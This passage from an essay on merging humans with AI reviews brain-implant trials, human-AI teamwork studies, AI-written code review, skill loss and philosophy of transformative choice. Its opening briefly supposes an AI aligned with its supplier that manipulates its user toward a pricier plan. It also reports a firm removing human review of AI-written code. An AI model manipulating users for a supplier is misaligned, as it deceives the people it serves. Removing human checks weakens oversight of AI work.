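An AI that wanted what its partner wanted would have no reason to work around or mislead her, even if it could write to her brain. But an AI can be aligned with its supplier instead, and it might then steer her towards the $500 plan. Even an AI loyal only to her would leave her exposed to price rises, unwanted updates and bankruptcy, because those depend on the supplier.

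Value drift would also remain a problem. Suppose a merged lawyer asks her AI to make her enjoy contracts more and miss her children less. If the AI does whatever she currently wants, it will agree, and it will agree again if she asks for more next month. If it refuses because she would have been appalled by the request before she merged, it overrules her current values to protect her old ones. She could tell the AI in advance which requests to refuse, but she would have to do so before merging, when she knew least about what she might later have good reason to want.

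## What people and AI achieve together today

Some advocates of merging want it to keep people relevant, which requires the human to add something the AI lacks, while others want greater minds, which requires the person herself to become more able. Nobody has merged with an AI, but many people work with one on a screen, and several dozen have electrodes that connect their brains to a computer. Researchers have measured what both groups can do.

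### What implants deliver

Casey Harrell has ALS and can no longer speak clearly or use his hands. In the BrainGate2 trial, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his motor cortex that controls speech. When he tries to talk, software estimates which sounds he is attempting, and a language model chooses the most likely words from a vocabulary of 125,000. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaged 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job. He also used it to write his half of a post with Card about the research.

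In formal tests, Harrell repeated sentences from a screen. When he tried to say them aloud, the system got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. He came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and less tiring but lowered accuracy in the tests to 96.5%. At that rate, an 11-word sentence would be entirely correct about two times in three. In daily life, he marked 53% of his 183,060 sentences as exactly right and 26% as mostly right, and he corrected another 13% himself.

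This is still a large advance. Two earlier speech implants reached 62 and 78 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review.

Other implants let people type by trying to move their fingers. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The participant who reached that speed has a spinal cord injury and can still speak. The other participant, who has ALS and cannot speak, typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

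Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's own figures from January 2026, when it had 21 participants. The fastest typed 40 words a minute, and several moved a cursor about as well as an able-bodied person moves a mouse. Neuralink says its device has caused no serious adverse events. The pivotal trial should provide better evidence, but Silverman notes that Neuralink has not announced how many people will take part or how long the trial will run.

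After Noland Arbaugh received his Neuralink implant, some of its electrode threads pulled back out of his brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that Musk said only 10% to 15% of Arbaugh's implant was working. Neuralink changed its methods in response and says the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. In the first of those 20, about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes worked.

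All these people have paralysis or have lost their speech. The same is true of the 29 cases in *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication*, a 2025 review of 15 studies of implants that record from inside the cortex. Ten involved ALS, six a brainstem stroke and 13 a spinal cord injury. No healthy person took part, so these trials tested treatment, not enhancement.

A memory experiment that Robert Hampson and colleagues published in 2018 came closer to enhancement. They worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a region that helps to form memories. Stimulating it in patterns based on each patient's successful recall raised scores on memory tests by about a third. But epilepsy often damages memory, so this may have been repair too. The device also supplied no knowledge or reasoning from an AI.

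### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second, whether or not it involves the fingers. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They therefore think Musk is wrong to blame slow fingers for what he calls people's "bandwidth problem" in communicating with a computer.

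Their simplest example is a skilled typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is two words a second, or about 10 characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, because a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can usually guess what comes next. The typist therefore produces

2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits a second.

The same formula gives a rough comparison with the implants. It makes no deduction for errors, so it flatters them slightly:

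| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by implant, Brown University's faster participant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing by implant, Neuralink's fastest | 40 | 3.3 |
| Harrell's speech implant in daily life | 56 | 4.7 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's target for its speech trial | 140 | 12 |
| Clear narration aloud | 160 | 13 |

The target of 140 words comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Reaching it would transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but a healthy user could do at least as well by talking.

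Zheng and Meister test whether people think much faster than they can move by looking at competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold and solving it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits a second. He barely needed his hands while studying the cube, yet he was no faster than the typist. Competitors who memorise a shuffled pack of cards manage about 18 bits a second.

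Zheng and Meister conclude that our sense of having a rich inner life that our fingers are too slow to express is an illusion. They suggest that because we could think any of about a thousand things in the next second, it feels as if we could think them all at once. They predict that Elon Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through electrodes at about 10 bits a second, so he could use a telephone instead.

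Ten bits a second is only a rough figure. Their table ranges from about 5 for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and lists 39 for speech, counted by a different method. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, an article for the implant maker Paradromics, Angle describes the limit as under 50. A limit of 50 would allow a useful gain over typing, but nothing like the thousandfold gains people expect from computers.

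A faster implant would not necessarily let a person communicate faster. Paradromics reports benchmarks of more than 200 bits a second for its device, but that is how much information the device can carry, not how much a person can express. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) separates three quantities that people tend to confuse when they discuss bandwidth: how many signals a device can record, how many brain states software can tell apart, and how much the person means to communicate. Adding electrodes increases the first and often the second, but the third depends on how fast the person can form an intention and confirm it.

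Suppose an implant detects that a woman's brain has prepared the word "resign" while she drafts an email to her manager. She may be about to write it, or she may be considering it before choosing something milder. The implant has read her brain correctly in both cases, but only she can decide which word to send. The deeper the implant reads, the more half-formed words it finds for her to accept or reject.

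Jiang also notes that every measurement in Zheng and Meister's survey comes from people using their natural bodies, so the brain might form plans faster than any experiment has measured. He treats this as an open question but expects diminishing returns. He is more doubtful about sending skills into the brain. A pianist's skill depends on her own hands, hearing and habits of correcting mistakes, so copying the activity in her cortex into someone with different hands would not make him a pianist.

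Zheng and Meister's estimate counts against implants whose only benefit is speed. It bears much less on an implant that improved thinking itself, because a good idea can be short. A physicist needs only a few bits to tell an AI to try a different equation, and those bits could save a year's work. The human share of the achievement depends on whether people still send bits that improve the result.

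### Whether a pair beats its better half

For *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone gathered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that each measured how well people did alone, an AI did alone and the two did together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the AI systems produced outputs such as classifications or scores rather than generating text or images.

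Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely new studies. They used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But in the 171 results that also included a test of the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

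Adding a person can make things worse because she corrects some of the AI's mistakes but also overrules some of its right answers. Suppose the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, she fixes a fraction *c* of its mistakes, and she spoils a fraction *f* of its correct answers. The pair is then right in

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases. She improves on the AI only if *c*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

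Suppose a radiologist corrects 60% of an AI's mistakes but spoils 5% of its correct readings. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time, she raises accuracy to 91.5%. If a new version is right 98% of the time and she works exactly as before, she lowers accuracy to 94.3%, because the AI makes so few mistakes that she spoils more readings than she corrects.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why it is hard for a person to keep adding something as AI improves. She might still do so by overruling the AI only when she is nearly certain, or by taking over the parts of the work that she does better. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pairs did better when they divided the work into separate subtasks, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

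Results varied enormously between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. The comparison with the better partner is also demanding, because the better partner is identified after the results are in. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably tested AI weaker than today's.

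### The fate of chess teams

In chess, the partnership between people and computers has changed over decades. Garry Kasparov's essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) describes an early example, his 1998 match against Veselin Topalov, in which both players used a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Much of his advantage had come from calculating tactics, which the computers now did for both players.

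In 2005, a website held a chess tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs using three ordinary machines won. Kasparov attributed their win to their skill at directing the computers and choosing which positions to examine more deeply. Human skill still affected the result, though chess talent was less important than before.

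Scott Alexander says a human now adds nothing to a chess engine. Correspondence chess can partly test this, because its main international federation lets players consult engines and gives them days for each move. Nearly all top games now end in draws. This fits Alexander's claim, since a player with good ideas of her own should beat opponents who merely copy an engine. But it doesn't prove the claim, because perfect play may lead to a draw, so her ideas might not be enough to win. A better test would be a long match between players using engines and an engine running alone on equal hardware.

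Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so engines could improve by playing themselves millions of times. Most work has neither. Software is in between, since a program either runs or fails, but people still have to decide what it should do.

### Who checks the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it goes in.

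At one company, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, using other developers in the same month as a control. They cautiously estimate that AI raised output by about 46%. The gain grew the longer people used the tools, but it was small and uncertain in the company's older code.

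The company's total number of pull requests tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company kept up mainly by letting AI check the AI's work. Other programmers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that growing volumes of code can tire reviewers, who then check less thoroughly or not at all. Developers who used AI to help with reviews found it useful but had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. One firm, StrongDM, has given up on human review and includes the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans" in its instructions to its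 AI agents.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers later had to undo about the same share of changes even though humans checked less of the work. Perhaps much of the old reviewing had achieved little, in which case the human contribution was already smaller than it looked. But the share of undone changes doesn't capture security holes, code that nobody understands well enough to repair, or faults that take a year to surface.

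Other evidence suggests that AI-written code needs more checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The paper's own study, at its authors' company, found no increase in rounds, though AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval.

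The company may not be typical. It had unlimited budgets for AI tools, plenty of new code and managers keen on AI, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on the gains. But Zheng and Meister's figures would lead us to expect the bottleneck. AI can write code faster than anyone can read it, and a reviewer with an implant would still have to understand it.

The developers have kept one part of the work, deciding which features to build, and nothing in the study suggests that AI has taken this over. That is a real contribution, but it consists of giving instructions, which may not need a closer connection to the machine.

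### Longer tasks without a person

AI can also complete increasingly long tasks alone. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a time horizon: the length of task, based on how long it would take a skilled person, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tests could not reliably measure anything longer.

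Suppose a programmer gives an AI one instruction per task. With one-hour tasks, she makes eight decisions for what used to be a day's work. With 16-hour tasks, she makes only one decision for every two days' work, though each decision matters more.

A model fails half the time on tasks at its time horizon, so *a*/(1 − *a*) is only 1, and she improves the results if she fixes a larger share of its failures than she spoils of its successes. On much shorter tasks, it rarely fails and she may only hinder it. A person is therefore most useful on tasks near the limit of what AI can do, and that limit has moved quickly. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so she may remain useful for longer in work where people disagree about what counts as success.

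### What people can do when the AI is gone

Using AI can improve a person's work while making them worse at doing it alone. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish secondary school. Over four lessons, some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used the same model, which teachers had instructed to give hints rather than answers. A third group had only their books and notes. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

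| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Many students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answers. They learned less as a result, but thought they had learned as much as the others. Students given hints avoided this loss, but they learned no more than the group with books, despite doing far better during practice. The study covered only one school and four lessons, and the model often got the problems wrong.

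Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the AI arrived. The doctors found adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

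All the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be striking if a few months with AI had made them worse at spotting abnormalities. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. The two groups of patients may have differed, and the doctors had a heavier workload in the second period. The result justifies a proper trial, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar set of coding tools, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished slightly faster, though the difference could have been chance, and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Some of those with the assistant still did well, particularly those who asked it for explanations as well as code. But people chose how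 to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners.

AI can also improve what people can do without it. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught 194 physics students at Harvard two lessons. Each student had one lesson in class, with exercises and discussion, and the other at home with an AI tutor. On tests of the material, students gained more than twice as much from the tutor's lesson, and most spent less time on that lesson. The teachers had carefully written the tutor's instructions and supplied worked solutions so that it would guide students one step at a time. The trial covered two lessons at an unusually selective university, and the researchers tested students soon afterwards, so it doesn't show how much they remembered months later.

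The results are consistent if people learn from the work they do themselves. Kestin's tutor left each step to the student, whereas the Turkish chatbot would solve the whole problem for anyone who asked. A student could use the same model either way, so how much she learns depends partly on the model's instructions and partly on whether she resists asking it for answers.

Losing a skill isn't always a loss overall. Few people mind being slow at long division, because a calculator is always available and almost never wrong. The loss matters more when the AI might be unavailable, or when the person is supposed to catch its errors. Suppose the radiologist got out of practice and fixed only 40% of the AI's mistakes. If the AI was still right 90% of the time, the pair's score would fall from 91.5% to 89.5%, slightly below the AI alone.

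### From working together to merging

The evidence favours some ways of working with AI on a screen over others. A hospital could have radiologists read some scans without AI, to keep them in practice and to measure whether they still add anything. A school could use AI tutors that withhold answers. Someone who only wants a task done well may do best to leave it entirely to the AI, if tests show that the AI does it better alone. These choices require knowing how well the person alone, the AI alone and the pair perform, but most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected never tested the AI alone.

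The same evidence is a weaker guide to merging. The losses of skill came from a few lessons or a few months of use, with time away from the AI in between. A merged person might have no time away, so her unaided abilities could fade further, though she might rarely need them. And if artificial parts had replaced some of her brain, nobody could test her without the AI, because removing it would injure her.

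A close connection might also remove the problem that holds back human-AI pairs today. A reviewer struggles to judge an AI's code because she has to work out what it does from the outside. If a merger gave her the AI's understanding directly, she could judge the code as easily as her own. This is the deepest level of connection Urban and Naam describe, and no existing device does anything like it. For now, the studies of people working at screens are better evidence about the implants a company could sell in the next few years than about the mergers advocates eventually hope for.

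Researchers could use today's implants to test whether a brain connection helps people work with AI better than speaking does. Neuralink's participants include people with spinal cord injuries who can speak normally. Each could do the same work with the same AI twice, once through the implant and once by voice, and researchers could also test the person and the AI separately. If participants did no better with the implant than by voice, its value to a healthy person would have to come from something other than a faster connection.

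## Whether we can judge a value before we can appreciate it

We can't learn whether life with a greater mind would be worth having by measuring how well people work with AI. Bostrom's case rests on goods that nobody has experienced, but Mill's judges must know both lives they compare. Anyone deciding whether to merge has to judge the new life before living it. The philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) argues in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience*, that our usual way of making decisions fails in such cases.

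### The vampires' invitation

Paul asks her readers to imagine that they have one chance to become vampires. The bite is painless and brings immortality, great strength and new senses. All their friends have already accepted. The friends drink only animal blood and say they would never go back, but when asked what it's like, they answer that a mere human couldn't understand. Paul thinks it would be unwise to rely on their word alone, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

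She calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn in no other way and also changes what they care about. Tasting durian teaches them something new but doesn't change what they care about. Some people love this Asian fruit and others find it repulsive, so people who have never tried it can't choose between durian and pineapple by taste, however many descriptions they read. At worst, they will dislike their breakfast. Becoming a vampire would also change their preferences, and they could never change back.

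Standard decision theory tells her to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. She can't do this if she doesn't know what an outcome would be worth to her. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes the missing value of the experience as a hole in the calculation, and she can't fill it by thinking harder.

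Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply the argument to enhancement. They start from three premises:

1. A choice is rational by the chooser's own values only if she has enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough information about a transformative experience beforehand.
3. Some enhancements would be transformative.

They conclude that it may be impossible to choose some enhancements rationally in this sense. They compare the chooser to a game-show contestant who wants the box with more money. Knowing that one box is orange and fluffy and the other is purple and shiny doesn't help her choose.

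The argument applies best to a mind that could follow Bostrom's later music, or to Urban and Naam's deepest level of connection. It doesn't apply to a healthy person who buys an implant just to type faster, because she would know roughly what she was getting.

It also doesn't give anyone a reason to refuse. Someone who turns the vampires down doesn't know what she is missing, so she can't justify her refusal by comparing the two lives either. A critic of merging would need a further reason, perhaps that people should keep a life they know to be good. That may be sensible, but it is the kind of preference for the status quo that Bostrom and Ord want people to justify.

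Some philosophers doubt that our ignorance is so complete, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their replies. Someone who has cared for a much younger brother knows something about being a parent, and someone who has eaten green and red grapes can make a fair guess about a yellow one. Bostrom's early enhancements are like the yellow grape, since most people already know a little of them. But these replies are weakest when someone gains a whole new sense, and the later enhancements would be more like that.

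Reaching the later enhancements in small steps would help only partly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives love as an example. Smiling at a new acquaintance isn't transformative, and neither is having coffee or dinner with them. But decades later, a person may find that these steps led to a bond she could never have imagined. Someone who enhanced herself gradually might likewise judge each next step well without being able to judge where the steps would take her. After the first few steps, she would also be judging with altered values.

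### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is to choose based on whether we want to discover who we will become. For example, you can decide whether you want to find out what durian tastes like without already knowing the taste. This fits Bostrom's view, since he wants people to explore the posthuman realm.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) objects that Paul's solution leaves out too much. He points out that eating durian and discovering its taste are the same event, so redescribing the choice doesn't change its outcomes. Discovery is only one of the things that make an outcome good or bad. If we may ignore all the others because we can't know one of them, we might as well decide by moral value alone, or by beauty alone.

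His objection is a serious one for mergers. A person who lost her sight would also discover what that was like and who she became, but few people would count this as much of a reason to go blind. Curiosity can justify an experiment that does little harm and ends soon. It can add to the case for a permanent change, but somebody still has to estimate whether the change would be good.

### Weighing the selves

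Pettigrew thinks we can make that estimate by treating our own future reactions as we treat the weather. In his example, he doesn't know how much he would value being a parent, but he could ask parents. Suppose 10% of them value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If he has no reason to think himself unusual, his expected value is

0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

He should then adopt a child only if remaining childless would be worth less than −0.8 to him.

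Paul replies that someone who decides this way lets statistics about strangers replace her own point of view, and so doesn't really own the choice. Pettigrew answers that he consults the statistics only because they are evidence about himself. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that a person may belong to an exceptional group without knowing it. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who refuse pain relief do, a woman who hasn't decided about pain relief doesn't know that her own chance of doing so is one half.

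Pettigrew's answer to Paul seems right for parenthood, because we can ask millions of parents. But nobody has yet merged with an AI, so a person considering it would have to invent the percentages.

Changing preferences raise a further problem, because a person's past, present and future selves may value the same life differently. Pettigrew compares a person to a corporation made up of all these selves, with the present self as its chief executive. She should use her present beliefs about what is likely to happen, but a weighted average of what all her selves value:

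*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ,

where each *U* is the value that one self gives the outcome, and the weights add up to 1. A self gets more weight if it is more closely connected to the present one, for instance by sharing its memories, beliefs and values. A past self may also get more weight if it made sacrifices from which the present self benefits.

Take a cellist who is considering a merger that would let her hear new kinds of music but end her interest in the cello. The numbers are invented, and each self scores the two lives as follows:

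| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| She merges | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| She stays as she is | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Staying as she is always scores 6. The score for merging depends on the weights:

| Weights for past, present and future | Score for merging | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One third each | 5.0 | Stay |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 6.3 | Merge |
| 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 | 4.1 | Stay |

The last set of weights would suit a merger that left her with little in common with her future self. On Pettigrew's proposal, the more a merger changes someone, the less her later delight counts in its favour, so the most radical mergers are hard to justify unless that delight is enormous.

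The future self's score of 10 is also a guess. If the cellist might instead find the new music worthless and score the merged life at 0, even with the second set of weights she should merge only if she is at least 94% sure she will delight in the music. The comparison also requires all three selves to use the same scale. Pettigrew notes that some philosophers doubt we can compare values this way even between selves of one ordinary person, and a merged self might differ from the cellist far more than she differs from herself at 20.

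### Approval after the change

Someone who merged might be sincerely glad she did, even if it left her worse off. Suppose the cellist would score her merged life at 7 and look back on her old one as a 2, but would have scored her life at 8 if she had stayed as she was. She would be glad she merged, even though her life would have scored a point higher if she hadn't. Pettigrew therefore rejects the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". She should compare how each life would seem to the self who lived it, not how both would seem to the merged self.

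Pettigrew's comparison counts each self's enjoyment regardless of how it came about. In another of his examples, a laboratory offers him two menus. The first is a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, followed by lemon sorbet. The second is a pill that makes him hate dark chocolate ice cream, followed by that ice cream. He thinks he should obviously choose the first, and he is surely right when the choice is only about dessert. But a merger could produce approval in the same way, by changing the person until she liked whatever it gave her.

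Something similar happened to a patient in Amsterdam. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a 59-year-old man who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, and his symptoms fell from extremely severe to mild. He had never cared much about music, and for decades his favourites had been the Rolling Stones, the Beatles and some Dutch songs. About six months after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio. For years afterwards he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash and never tired of him. But whenever the stimulators ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing.

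Mr B.'s enthusiasm evidently depended on the current, though Mantione and colleagues suggest that his new confidence may have been part of the cause. His enthusiasm alone was poor evidence of how good the songs were, since the current might have made him love something else. He could still have been right about Johnny Cash, whose music millions of people love without brain stimulation.

Two other listeners hear the same difficult string quartet. One spends a year learning to follow it and comes to love it. The other first takes a drug that makes any noise delightful. Both say truthfully that they are glad they changed. Three kinds of evidence could help distinguish the two cases.

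Researchers could test whether each listener's delight responds to real features of the music by playing the quartet with some wrong notes or with its sections out of order. The first listener would enjoy it less, while the second would enjoy even the noise of a vacuum cleaner just as much. Mr B. passes this test fairly well, because he responded to Cash's low, raw voice and fast rhythms and preferred the recordings from the 1970s and 1980s, when the voice was fuller.

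The listeners could also give reasons that other people can check. The first could point out where the cello repeats the opening tune upside down, and a friend who hasn't taken the course could find the place in the score. A merged person might not be able to explain posthuman music like this. Her mathematics could be easier to verify, because people can often check a proof they couldn't have found. If her proofs held up, we would have some reason to trust her about the music too, though she could be good at proofs and still have poor taste in music.

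Finally, researchers could undo the change and ask again. The first listener would still love the quartet after the course ended, whereas the second would be baffled by his old enthusiasm once the drug wore off. Mr B. lost his preference when the change was reversed. But this test can mislead if undoing the change removes the ability to perceive the thing as well as the liking for it. A deaf woman who switches off her cochlear implant can't enjoy a song, but she can remember that she did and judge that hearing it was worthwhile. A merged person who disconnected might likewise lose the ability to appreciate the music and still think the merged life better. Researchers would have to rule out craving, since people who stop taking an addictive drug also want it back.

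Brain implants already raise a version of this problem. Most implants that read brain signals are still in trials, although in March 2026 China approved one for clinical use that helps paralysed people with hand movement. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss volunteers who agree beforehand that surgeons will remove the device when the trial ends. Some come to experience the device as part of themselves, as did the epilepsy patient who lost hers. Zhao and Lin accept that the original consent may have been valid, but deny that it always settles whether removal is right years later. They propose asking participants again at intervals, and letting them decide separately whether to leave the research and whether to have the device removed.

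Their proposal sensibly gives weight to the later self, who knows what living with the device is like. It works best for a device that restores movement or warns of seizures, because other people can see what the patient gains. If an implant also stimulated her reward system, it could itself cause her attachment to it, so asking her again would tell us less.

### People who don't hear what others hear

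Some people can't appreciate ordinary music, which puts them in roughly the position we are all in with posthuman music. Researchers distinguish between people who get no pleasure from music and people who can't perceive it normally.

Musical anhedonia is a lack of pleasure in music that isn't better explained by poor perception, depression or a general inability to feel pleasure. Researchers measure it with the Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire. According to *Twin modelling reveals partly distinct genetic pathways to music enjoyment*, the questionnaire has 20 items on experiences such as getting chills, relaxing to music and wanting to dance, and total scores run from 20 to 100. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged* uses a cut-off of 65, which marks off the lowest tenth of scores. Researchers exclude low scorers who are depressed or enjoy little of anything, so the cut-off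 doesn't mean that a tenth of people have musical anhedonia.

*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* describes an extreme case, a person known as BW, who scored −9 on a rescaled version of the questionnaire on which other people averaged 50. On a second questionnaire, about physical pleasures in general, BW's answers indicated a lack of pleasure on 91% of the items about sound, compared with 20% for other people, and on 22% of the remaining items, compared with 17%. BW's indifference was therefore almost entirely limited to sound.

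People with congenital amusia, often called tone deafness, fail to notice wrong notes in a melody, although their hearing, language and intelligence are normal. *The genetic basis of music ability* cites an older estimate that 4% of people have it. In one study of families, 39% of the close relatives of people with amusia had it, compared with 3% of a control group. The overall rate depends heavily on the cut-off researchers use. In *Revising the diagnosis of congenital amusia*, one cut-off gives 6.3% and another 13.5% in the same sample.

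The difference in perception can be large. *Influence of Background Musical Emotions on Attention in Congenital Amusia* reports that 15 people with amusia detected a pitch change of a quarter of a semitone 33% of the time on average, compared with 93% for 15 people without it. But people with amusia don't necessarily avoid music. In *Pitch contour impairment in congenital amusia*, 14 people with amusia were much worse than 14 without it at telling melodies apart, but the groups didn't differ significantly in hours spent listening to music. The groups were small, and hours of listening don't measure pleasure. Still, it seems that some people hear a tune well but feel nothing, and that others keep listening to music even though they miss much of the tune.

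This matters for merging because an implant that let someone perceive more wouldn't necessarily let her enjoy more. Bostrom's posthuman listener needs both. If she gained only the perception, she might describe every layer of the new music and still be as bored by it as BW is by Mozart.

Cochlear implants show that a device can also give access to only part of a good. An implant replaces thousands of sensory cells with at most about two dozen electrodes, so it conveys rhythm much better than pitch. People who lost their hearing as adults can compare music through the implant with what they remember, and they often find melodies hard to follow. Someone deaf from birth has no such memory. Paul uses the case of a man born deaf who is deciding whether to get an implant as a real example of transformative choice. He can't know what hearing would be like for him, and he may have built his life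 around the Deaf community. If he got the implant and enjoyed music through it, his enjoyment would be real, but he couldn't tell how much of the music he was missing. The first people to merge with AI wouldn't know how much of posthuman music they were missing either.

### What to believe on other people's word

BW can reasonably believe that music is a great good for other people. They spend money on it, cross countries to hear it, and cry at it when they have nothing to gain by pretending. Someone with amusia can also test their claims. She could ask a pianist to put a wrong note in some of ten unfamiliar tunes, play all ten to two friends in separate rooms, and see whether the friends pick out the same tunes. If they do, they are responding to something in the music that she can't hear.

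It's harder for BW to decide whether music would be good for BW. Other people's delight in music doesn't suggest that buying concert tickets would help, because BW already knows that music doesn't affect BW the way it affects most people. Their delight is better evidence about a treatment that would give BW an ordinary response to music. After the treatment, BW would resemble the billions of people who already have that response, and their lives show that loving music seldom crowds out everything else.

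*Rational transformative decision-making* sets out three conditions under which someone could rationally choose a transformative experience she wants. She must know that getting what she wanted has usually turned out well for her, and she must know from others' testimony that people who wanted the experience found it good. The choice also mustn't be bad overall for other reasons, such as being morally wrong. A woman who wants to burn an enemy's car fails this last condition, even if she would enjoy the revenge. BW could meet all three if a treatment existed and earlier patients who had wanted it were pleased. The first person to merge with an AI couldn't meet the testimony condition, because nobody could yet tell her what it was like.

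Evidence from music gives some support to the belief that there are goods we don't know about. BW's case refutes the argument that posthuman music can't be worth much because we can't imagine enjoying it, since BW could say the same of Mozart. If some people lack access to goods that others enjoy, quite possibly all of us lack access to other goods. But BW and Bostrom's valley tribe have reliable witnesses to the goods they're missing, and we have none. If everyone had amusia, a philosopher might correctly guess that there were pleasures nobody could feel, but she would have no reason to think they involved pitch, and even less reason to pay for a particular operation on her ears.

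The first people to merge could describe the experience. Everyone else could then check their claims, so people who waited would choose with better information. The first people, though, would have little to rely on except curiosity and a guess. Their testimony would be stronger if they could undo the merger and still recommended it afterwards.

### Whether value depends on our responses

How much testimony can establish also depends on what value is. On a response-dependent view, such as Lewis's, something is valuable because suitable beings would respond to it in a certain way under suitable conditions, just as a joke is funny because it would amuse people who understood it. On a response-independent view, something can be valuable whatever anyone would feel about it, and a good judge detects its value without creating it.

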